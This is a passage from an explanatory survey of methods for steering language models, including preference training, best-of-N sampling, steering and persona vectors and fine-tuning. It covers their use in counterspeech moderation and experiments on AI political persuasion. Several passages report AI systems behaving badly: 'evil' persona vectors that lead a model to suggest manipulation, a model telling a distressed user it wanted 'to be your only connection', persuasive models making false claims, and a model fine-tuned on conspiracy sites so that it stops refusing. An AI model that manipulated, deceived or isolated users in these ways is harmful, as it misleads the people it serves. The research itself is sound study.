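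DPO can also overfit annotators' choices. If they preferred the calm reply in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, measured relative to the original model, widens. The penalty for drifting from the original model then becomes ineffective. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a finite target for the gap and penalizes the model for overshooting as well as for falling short, which makes it less likely to overfit mistaken or accidental choices.

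Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning but remains popular because it's much simpler. It also doesn't need human annotators. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models, the developers took the chosen replies from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

### Picking the best of several drafts

A reward model can also steer a language model without changing its weights. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the operator posts the highest-scoring one. If one draft in ten is calm, the chance of at least one calm draft is 34% with four drafts, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Lambert writes that the "Pro" versions of some chatbots use related techniques.

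Generating and scoring several drafts takes extra computation for every reply, but a developer can instead do it once and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring drafts. Successful projects have used 10 to 30 drafts or more for each prompt. With either method, errors in the reward model matter more as the number of drafts grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a draft that the model scores too highly.

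### Steering vectors

A model computes each word in a series of layers, and at each layer the activations for a word form a vector, h, often of several thousand numbers. Activation steering rests on the hypothesis that an attribute such as calmness corresponds roughly to a direction among these vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, find such a direction by collecting 500 texts that show the attribute and 500 that show its opposite. They record the activations at one layer, average them within each group and subtract:

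v = average h with the attribute − average h without it

To steer a reply, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer:

h → h + a × v

If a layer had only two activations, they might average (3, 1) for calm replies and (1, 1.5) for hostile ones, so the difference would be v = (2, −0.5). At a strength of a = 0.5, adding av would change a word's activations from (1, 2) to (2, 1.75). The later layers then work from the changed activations, which makes words that usually follow calm text more likely. A negative a changes the activations in the opposite direction, so the same vector can make a reply more hostile.

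In 2025, Anthropic researchers automated the search for these directions, calling the results persona vectors. According to Lambert, a developer supplies only a trait's name and description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model then writes pairs of system prompts that encourage and discourage the trait, and the target model answers under both. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of prompt. Applying an "evil" vector at a strength of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 leads it to suggest manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces extreme content.

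Persona vectors have uses besides steering. Measuring how far a model's activations point along a vector before it starts writing helps predict how strongly the reply will show the trait. The same measurement can flag training examples that would shift a model's character. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't need to move in that direction to fit the data. When they remove the vector afterwards, the model shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

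A program can also steer a model only when necessary. Lambert describes work by Lu and colleagues, who computed vectors for more than 275 characters, including teachers, engineers and tricksters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant persona. In long emotional conversations, the model's activations drifted away from that persona, and one model told a simulated user in distress that it wanted "to be your only connection". Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activations along the assistant direction. When the activations fall below it, the program adds just enough of the assistant vector to bring them back to the minimum.

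Combining several vectors is harder. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Linear Steering* that averaging vectors dilutes each one, and that adding them often causes interference or less fluent text. They instead train a small neural network to recognize several tones or debating styles from the activations. They then use its gradient to shift the activations towards the wanted combination, much as PPLM does for one attribute.

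### Why too large a step garbles the text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength grows, the model's output stops depending on the prompt. Models rescale their activations to a standard size before choosing a word, so only their direction affects the choice. In the two-number example, two posts with activations (1, 2) and (−3, 5) move to (201, −48) and (197, −45) at a strength of 100. These point in almost the same direction, so the model would give almost the same next-word probabilities for both posts.

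At moderate steering strengths, many words related to the attribute become more likely. As the strength increases further, most of these words become less likely again, and a few dominate. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the topic. Even weak steering increases prediction error. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, this increase at first grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the added error.

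*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a complementary explanation. During training, a layer's activations stay within a limited region, and the later layers learn to process only activations from that region. A small step along the steering vector v stays close to the region, but a large one leaves it, and the later layers then produce nonsense. The paper gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text breaks down sooner when a vector pushes a model towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one, which gives moderators an advantage over trolls.

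Operators therefore have to search for a suitable strength. Oozeer and colleagues try a value between about 0.1 and 1,024 and have another language model rate the text's coherence from 0 to 100. If the score is high enough, they try a higher value, and otherwise a lower one. After twelve rounds, they keep the largest value that passed. A single setting still won't suit every post. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that some inputs hardly respond to a vector and others shift the wrong way.

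### Prompts and vectors as changes to one belief

An instruction and a steering vector can produce similar replies, and recent work offers a common explanation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as changes to a belief, by which they mean the probability p that the model assigns to a concept, such as speaking as a particular persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and a steering vector changes how likely the concept was before any evidence. On the scale of log-odds, the two effects simply add up:

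log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a × m + γ × Nᵏ

Here b is the starting point, m is the strength of the vector and N is the number of examples. Fitting the formula to a model's answers gives b, a, γ and k. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without examples or a vector, the model adopts the persona 2% of the time. Sixteen examples add 4 to the log-odds and bring this to 50%. With a vector that adds 2, four examples are enough to reach 50%. The vector's effect also depends on the prompt. It raises the probability from 2% to 12% without examples, but from 50% to 88% after sixteen. Near the midpoint, a slight change in either the prompt or the vector can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour abruptly.

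Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave the model up to 128 example answers from one of five personas, added vectors of various strengths, and asked whether it would make certain statements, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This is strong support for the formula in a narrow case. The answers were only "yes" or "no", the formula fits averages better than single answers, and in at least one other model the vectors had no clear effect. A reply on Mill Road involves many choices at once, and nobody has shown that a single belief governs all of them.

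In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same text through a model with and without a steering instruction and measured the difference in activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some words and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added with equal strength at every word. They therefore trained a small component that sets the vector's strength at each word based on the activations there. This brought activation steering closer to prompting, and it compared favourably on some tests. Ordinary vectors can produce much less coherent text than prompting does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) rated the coherence of steered text at 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

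Xu and colleagues extend the comparison to training. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Adding a scaled steering vector, a × v, to the result is the same as changing the bias, so a developer can store it permanently in the weights. Fine-tuning can change both W and the bias, while LoRA changes W through its two thin matrices. In the paper's experiments, increasing the strength of steering, fine-tuning or LoRA had a similar effect. The attribute became stronger and then levelled off, while text quality declined.

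### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Material | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | Posts with good replies | One training run |
| Soft prompt or prefix | Gradients and internal vectors | Posts with good replies | A smaller training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Comparisons of replies | Training a reward model, then the main model |
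| DPO or IPO | Weights | Comparisons of replies | One training run |
| Best of several drafts | Finished replies only | A reward model | Several drafts for every reply |
| Steering vector | Activations | Contrasting texts | One short preparation, then almost nothing |

A moderator who pays to use a chatbot through an API, which lets programs send it requests, can write a system prompt and pick the best of several drafts. Some companies also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples and the company keeps the weights, so the company can inspect the examples and refuse the job. The other methods usually require open weights, which anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't see how people use their copies or take the copies back.

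The amount of computing needed for training varies widely. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned its largest reasoning model, with 32 billion weights, at four different learning rates. Each run took 36 hours on 256 graphics processors, or about 37,000 processor-hours for all four. Their DPO runs each took about 18 hours on 64 processors, and one later stretch of reinforcement learning took 21 days on 224 processors. Finding a good procedure can require 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs.

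These figures are for a general-purpose model, and changing the tone of an existing one is much cheaper. In an exercise in Lambert's book, a model with 1 billion weights is fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, and its rambling answers become concise after a few hundred steps. Oozeer and colleagues computed each of their ordinary steering vectors from 100 contrasting pairs, for models with 3 to 7 billion weights. A small campaign or covert group could afford either method. Reinforcement learning on a large model is realistic mainly for companies, well-funded laboratories and states, though others can use the resulting model if its developer releases the weights.

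## Laboratory tests of whether steered models write what was asked

A moderator who steers a model towards calm replies can check whether the replies are calm before posting them. In laboratory tests, researchers make the same kind of check on hundreds or thousands of texts written by a steered model. They score the texts but don't measure their effect on readers.

### How researchers score the text

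Most tests use a classifier to estimate the probability that a text has the wanted attribute. For toxicity, researchers have long relied on Perspective, a classifier from Google that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. A good score doesn't show that the text makes sense, so researchers also measure fluency, often as perplexity. This is a measure of how predictable the text is to a separate language model, which gives its n words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

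perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The earlier probabilities for "Rents are rising", 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, give a perplexity of about 2.9. This means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but a low perplexity can mean that the text is dull. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) measured a perplexity of 35.4 for reference texts from existing collections and 12.7 for the output of a small unsteered model.

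BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that a generated text shares with another text, such as an expert's reply to the same post. BLEU mainly measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference, and ROUGE how much of the reference appears in the generated text. If the expert's reply about Mill Road is "The waiting list is open to everyone", the reply "The waiting list is closed to everyone" shares six of its seven words but means the opposite. "Anybody can apply for a flat" means much the same as the expert's reply but has no words in common with it. BERTScore reduces this problem by comparing vectors that represent the words rather than looking for exact matches.

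Researchers also use a second language model to grade each text against written criteria. Human ratings are slower and more expensive, so researchers often collect them for only a small sample of the texts.

### Control against fluency

RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, became the standard test for early detoxification methods. It contains about 100,000 sentence beginnings from web pages. A model continues each one 25 times, and a common measure is the share of beginnings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more on Perspective. Liu, Sap and colleagues used 10,000 harmless beginnings to test DExperts, their method that uses two small models. The share was 52% for GPT-2 both unsteered and with PPLM, 22% with GeDi and 13% with DExperts. Perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose from about 25 to 32 with DExperts and to 60 with GeDi.

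Elgaar and Amiri's comparison shows the trade-off more clearly. They asked for exact values of up to 40 measurable attributes, such as the number of words and the number of sophisticated words, and computed the squared error with each attribute measured in standard deviations. The unsteered model scored 2.00, about the same as the expected difference between two unrelated texts.

| Method | Attribute error | Perplexity |
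|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| PPLM | 5.99 | 10.7 |
| Mix&Match | 1.58 | 165.0 |
| Prompting Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 3.11 | 14.5 |
| LingGen | 1.08 | 15.4 |

Mix&Match, which repeatedly revises a text to satisfy several scoring models, came closer to the targets than the unsteered model, but its text had very high perplexity. PPLM's text was predictable but further from the targets than unsteered text. LingGen, Elgaar and Amiri's own method, trains the model to read the target values from an extra vector at the start of the text. Prompting did badly even with a model about 200 times the size of the one most other methods used, which fits the earlier point that instructions are a poor way to specify amounts. But moderators rarely need a reply with an exact number of sophisticated words, and tests with looser goals have favoured prompting.

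### Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. A judge model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and counts as zero if any of them is zero, so a response that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67.

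| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained on example responses) | 0.543 |
| Ordinary steering vector (difference of averages) | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The models were versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, where LoRA scored slightly lower. Today's leading models are far bigger and follow instructions better, so prompting's lead has probably grown.

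Ordinary steering vectors were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. In comparisons between a text that contained the concept and one that didn't, they scored the first higher about 94% of the time. As Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength, the responses followed instructions less and less with every vector they used. At earlier layers, the concept became more prominent and then faded, in line with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis of large steering steps.

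The low score for sparse autoencoders started a dispute. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of its many thousands of directions, called features. A language model then labels each feature with the concept it seems to represent. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from such labels and acknowledged that bad labels explained part of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each forum, they kept up to 50 features whose activity best matched a tag, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

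With these labels, steering by features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected well-matched features and took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used other concepts. They also found that the judge model gave a zero to some responses that plainly contained the concept. Even so, they don't recommend steering for everyday products, because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. A moderator with access to a good chatbot has little reason to prefer steering to a system prompt.

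### Diffusion models: on target and hard to read

Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and revise all positions together over dozens or hundreds of steps, instead of writing from left to right. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, steered four such models towards a positive tone, the topic of sport and a more formal or informal style. The usual approach, which they call uniform steering, adds the same push at every step.

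On DREAM, a model with 7 billion weights, uniform steering raised the classifiers' confidence that a text had the wanted attribute from 31% to 99.5%, averaged over the three attributes. But a judge model's rating of fluency fell from 3.75 to 2.05 out of 5. When Zhou and colleagues steered for two or three attributes together, confidence was still 95% but fluency was only 1.69. Steering would therefore look almost perfect if only the classifiers' results were reported.

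Relying on perplexity could also have hidden the damage. On another model, LLaDA, uniform steering for several attributes lowered fluency from 3.56 to 2.20, yet perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3 because strong steering had made the text repetitive, and repeated words are easy to predict. Zhou and colleagues therefore relied on the judge for this model, having found that the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters on fluency 73% of the time.

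They attribute much of the damage to timing. On MDLM, a small model, half of the change in topic had occurred after 2% of the steps, but half of the change in tone took until 23%. Steering after an attribute has settled disturbs the text for little gain. Their alternative concentrates the steering on the steps where the attribute is forming. On MDLM this kept the classifiers' confidence at 89% and reduced perplexity from 86 to 60, compared with 46 for unsteered text. It hardly helped on DREAM, where fluency rose only to 2.21 for single attributes and fell to 1.34 for combinations. Prompting DREAM instead kept fluency at 3.57, but the classifiers' confidence reached only 54%.

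### Data and generators for counterspeech

Steering a model toward a tone or topic is simpler than getting it to answer an abusive post well. Researchers have mostly trained and tested counterspeech generators on a few collections of hateful messages and replies. CONAN (2019) contains replies by experts. MultiCONAN (2021) covers more targets of hate, including race, religion, disability and gender, and consists of language-model drafts edited by people. The Reddit intervention data (2019) contain 5,020 conversations with replies by paid crowd workers.

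Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, compared four ways of generating replies with Llama 2, a model from 2023: prompting it for one reply, selecting the best of several, fine-tuning it on the collections, and using reinforcement learning to favour replies likely to lead to a civil conversation. They also gathered 14,973 replies by ordinary Reddit users and 14,208 by crowd workers.

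A classifier could tell the model's replies from human ones 99% of the time, except after fine-tuning, when it was right 86% of the time. Two research assistants were right 94 to 96% of the time for the other methods, but only 55% of the time for fine-tuned replies, little better than guessing. The model's replies were on average more polite than the human ones. Prompted replies tended to be long and full of stock phrases about constructive dialogue, and some objected to a single word while missing the point of the post. Reinforcement learning produced the most polite and least specific replies, with a median specificity of 1.5 out of 5.

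Human replies weren't always good examples to imitate. Many crowd workers had pasted the same sentence, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", under many posts. Ordinary users more often responded to what the post said, but they were also ruder. Fine-tuning on either group's replies therefore makes a model sound more human but doesn't necessarily make it a better moderator.

### Thirty-six configurations of one moderator

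Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested whether a model writes better replies when it knows more about the situation. They took 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums on US politics, two-thirds of them from the large general forum r/politics. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights wrote the replies. The generic version saw only the toxic comment and an instruction to answer respectfully as a moderator. The other configurations added one or more of the following:

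- **Conversation:** up to two earlier messages from the thread.
- **Community:** fine-tuning on about 7,500 comments and replies from the five forums.
- **Comment history:** ten earlier comments by the person who wrote the toxic one.
- **User summary:** a short description of that person's style and interests, which the model wrote from twenty comments.
- **Counterspeech training:** fine-tuning on MultiCONAN, the Reddit intervention data or both.

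The 36 configurations produced 4,608 replies, too many for people to rate, so Cima and colleagues first ranked the configurations with seven automatic scores. They then chose the best and worst configurations from each of three groups: those that used only information about the conversation or community, those that used only information about the user, and those that used both. Adding the generic version made seven configurations. From each, they picked the 20 replies with the most typical scores, 140 in all.

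Crowd workers rated the replies from 1 to 5 for relevance, suitability as counterspeech, truthfulness, persuasiveness and how much they seemed to come from an AI. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user.

| Configuration | Automatic rank in its group | Raters, compared with generic | No moderating language | Toxic |
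|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | not ranked | – | 0% | 0% |
| Conversation | worst | slightly better | 0% | 0% |
| Conversation and history | worst | better | 0% | 0% |
| MultiCONAN and community training | best | worse | 81% | 13% |
| Intervention training, history | worst | worse | 36% | 5% |
| Both counterspeech trainings, history | best | worse | 66% | 3% |
| MultiCONAN and community training, conversation, history | best | worse | 91% | 9% |

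Adding the conversation and the user's history to the prompt improved the ratings for suitability and for persuading the author, but only among raters who didn't see the context. Among those who did, adding the conversation alone improved the rating for persuading the author. Most other gains over the generic reply could have been chance. The four fine-tuned configurations seemed less artificial than the generic reply but did worse on every other measure. Nobody rated the remaining 29 configurations, so the study can't show how many of the 36 would have beaten the generic reply.

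*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, emphasized that contextual replies could outperform generic ones. The 2026 version adds an analysis of what went wrong in the contextual replies that did not, which suggests the problem was the training data rather than the context. The last configuration in the table received the same conversation and history as the successful one and differed only in its weights. It left moderating language, such as a request or an appeal to a norm, out of 116 of its 128 replies, while the untrained model included some in every reply. It answered a comment about "red tide" as a political slogan with "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

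A model trained on MultiCONAN learns to argue against a claim without addressing the person who made it. Training on the Reddit data teaches it to chat like other users, and 19% of those examples were toxic. Adding the Reddit data to the MultiCONAN training raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8% to 13.3%. The raters saw none of these toxic replies because the selection of typical replies had removed them, so the ratings probably understate how bad the fine-tuned models were. Llama 2 is an old model, and Cima and colleagues tested a newer one, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, only with automatic scores. Fine-tuning might harm a stronger model less, but that model would also need it less.

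### Why the automatic scores disagreed with people

The seven rated configurations form 21 pairs. The automatic ranking and the raters who saw the context agreed on which configuration was better in only 6 pairs, and in only 3 when Cima and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BERTScore. The two groups of raters agreed with each other on 17. The researchers had picked extreme cases, so another selection would change the exact numbers, but an operator who had trusted the automatic ranking would have deployed one of the worst models.

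The definitions of the scores explain much of this. "Relevance" was the overlap between the reply and the toxic comment, which a reply can increase by repeating the abuse. "Personalization" was similarity to the commenter's earlier comments, so a reply that sounded like an abusive user could score well. "Adaptation" was the difference from the generic reply, whether or not it was an improvement. Readability scores were higher for short sentences, and the fine-tuned replies averaged 12 to 19 tokens, compared with 56 to 74 for the others.

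Raters seem to have favored replies that sounded like a moderator, a quality these scores didn't measure. About 90% of the replies from models without fine-tuning contained a stock moderation phrase. Raters found these replies the most suitable, even though they also thought them the most likely to come from an AI. This casts some doubt on the idea that counterspeech must seem human to work.

Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, found a smaller disagreement of the same kind. They gave models human annotations of each hateful message, including the sort of trait it attributed to a group and whether it meant most members or all. Three native speakers rated the replies to 25 messages in each of three languages. In English, the average rating rose from 3.89 for replies based on the message alone to 4.63 for replies that also used the annotations and a one-sentence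 statement of the stereotype. Adding only the statement didn't help. BERTScores were slightly higher for the generic replies, because the more specific ones departed further from the experts' wording. In the Mill Road example, an annotator might note that the poster accuses all immigrant families of taking from others, which would show the model which claim to answer. Someone has to supply such annotations, although the FIRE system shows a model can produce a similar analysis itself.

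### Why a "persuasive" rating isn't persuasion

Cima and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a reply would persuade the toxic comment's writer to return to a civil conversation, and whether it would steer the whole discussion back. The workers were predicting the reaction of a stranger who never saw the reply, and the researchers did not measure the workers' own opinions before and after reading it. Damo and colleagues' rating of "effectiveness" is also an estimate, made by nine people in their twenties with backgrounds in computing, data science or communication.

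These predictions are also unreliable for individual replies. When Cima and colleagues' raters judged whether a reply would persuade the author, their agreement was 0.002, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One person's rating therefore barely predicts another's rating of the same reply, though averages over thousands of people can still reveal small differences between configurations. Raters who saw the context also rated every configuration as more persuasive, including the generic one, which hadn't used that context. The replies were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers presented them.

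People who dislike abuse may rate a polite rebuke as persuasive because they already agree with it, while the person being rebuked finds it patronizing. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

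## Survey experiments on which kinds of steering change minds

Survey experiments measure how a reply changes the reader's own opinion, so no one has to guess how other people would react. Researchers randomly assign participants to differently steered models and compare the results to find out which kinds of steering matter.

### The largest comparison

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reported three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The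 total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, because they came from 42,357 separate accounts.

Conversations moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. The average was 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed. Some participants had agreed from the start and had little room to move.

Among people who returned a month after the first experiment, the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2. For participants who had instead only read a 200-word message by the same model, the effect had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0. The conversation's advantage had almost disappeared, though each of the later figures is uncertain by at least a point either way.

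The experiments varied several kinds of steering separately:

| Change | Added effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model picks each reply (company models) | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
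| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### Model size and the companies' own training

Larger models usually also receive different chat training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took ten open models of different sizes and gave them all the same chat training. For these models, the effect of a conversation in the first experiment was roughly

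effect = 0.4 + 1.83 × log₁₀ C

where C is the amount of computation used in the original training, in units of 10²¹ operations. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, C is about 720, and the formula gives 5.7 points. For the version with 405 billion weights, C is about 36,000, and it gives 8.8. The measured effects were 5.2 and 8.7. Each doubling of the computation adds only about half a point.

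Among models whose developers did the final training, size predicted little about persuasiveness. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger, moved it by 10.5 and 9.1. Based on the trend across all models, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computation used for the largest models of May 2025 to match the gain between the two versions of GPT-4o.

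In that comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two versions are equally large, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either or what it changed between them. If they are equally large, something in the later training made the model more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show what, and it may not have been intended to improve persuasion.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion directly. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. They then used it as a reward model for best-of-N sampling, generating at least twelve drafts of every reply and picking the one it scored highest.

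With the reward model, the small Llama model's effect rose by half, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the August version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on company models. Their own system doesn't quite show this, because the small model relied on a reward model they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A covert group would need an equally effective open reward model.

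The gain was much smaller for company models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that company training makes a model's drafts more alike, which would leave less to gain from choosing among them. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of twelve is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the spread halves the possible gain.

Fine-tuning the two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning did help, but that subsequent preference training did not. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites,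 which made it comply. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied identity preference optimization (IPO) to pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's ratings more than the other.

The 835 participants, all US residents, each read texts from a single source on ten issues, such as Puerto Rican statehood and keeping the penny. They spent at least 45 seconds on each text. The table gives the average change on the study's answer scale.

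| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same model after IPO as well | 0.185 |

Persuasive fine-tuning added 0.075, or 0.30 standard deviations, and IPO added 0.03 standard deviations. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% intervals run from about 0.1 to 0.5 for fine-tuning and from about −0.2 to 0.2 for IPO, so IPO could still have a modest benefit. IPO's preference pairs came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, so the model had little new to learn from them.

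The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so imitating good conversations taught them little. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, and part of their gain may have come from teaching it to write an argument again. They didn't test a model without that training, which would have settled the question. Their reward signal was also weaker because it came from one existing collection of rated arguments rather than tens of thousands of conversations.

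There are other reasons to be cautious about the smaller study. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister it (publish an analysis plan in advance), and the data broke several assumptions of their planned analysis. A supplementary analysis predicts less change with IPO than without it at each of three starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal averages. GPT-4 was given a persuasive prompt and details about each reader, yet it did no better than neutral text. This is also puzzling, because other researchers regularly find that models of its generation persuade people.

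### Instructions and the number of claims

An operator who can't train a model can still tell it how to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others came from research on human persuasion. In deep canvassing, for example, the model asks about the person's views and listens before it argues, and in moral reframing it ties its position to values the person already holds.

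GPT-4o then counted the factual claims in each conversation that somebody could check. These are the results of the third experiment, which used only company models:

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
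| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

The instruction to give facts did best, and across all three experiments it increased the effect of a conversation from 8.3 points to 10.6. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. They could still work when people use them, since a canvasser who listens at the door may earn goodwill that a chatbot does not.

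Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.30 more points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in training, where the reward model increased persuasion most when it also increased the number of claims. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among company models.

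More claims did not always make the model more persuasive. Telling it to show that other people agree nearly tripled the number of claims but slightly reduced participants' agreement, so it matters what the claims are about. Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number grows. In the third experiment, the instruction to give facts added about 17 claims and 2.8 points compared with the basic instruction, or only 0.16 points per claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Most importantly, the researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims. A model told to give facts may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, and either could explain part of the gain.

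### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each of 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose:

- **Instruction:** With the instruction to give facts, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
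- **Company training:** The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- **Reward model:** Picking the most persuasive drafts lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

Fine-tuning had the opposite result, as it made the Llama models' claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points but barely more persuasive.

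The March GPT-4o gave people more true claims, as well as more false ones, when it was instructed to give facts, even though a smaller percentage of its claims were accurate. It made about 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, that is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and 2 false.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it persuaded slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, false claims added nothing to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The simplest reading is that models run out of good evidence and keep making claims anyway. However, the instruction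 to deceive changed accuracy so little that it was a weak test of how persuasive well-chosen lies could be.

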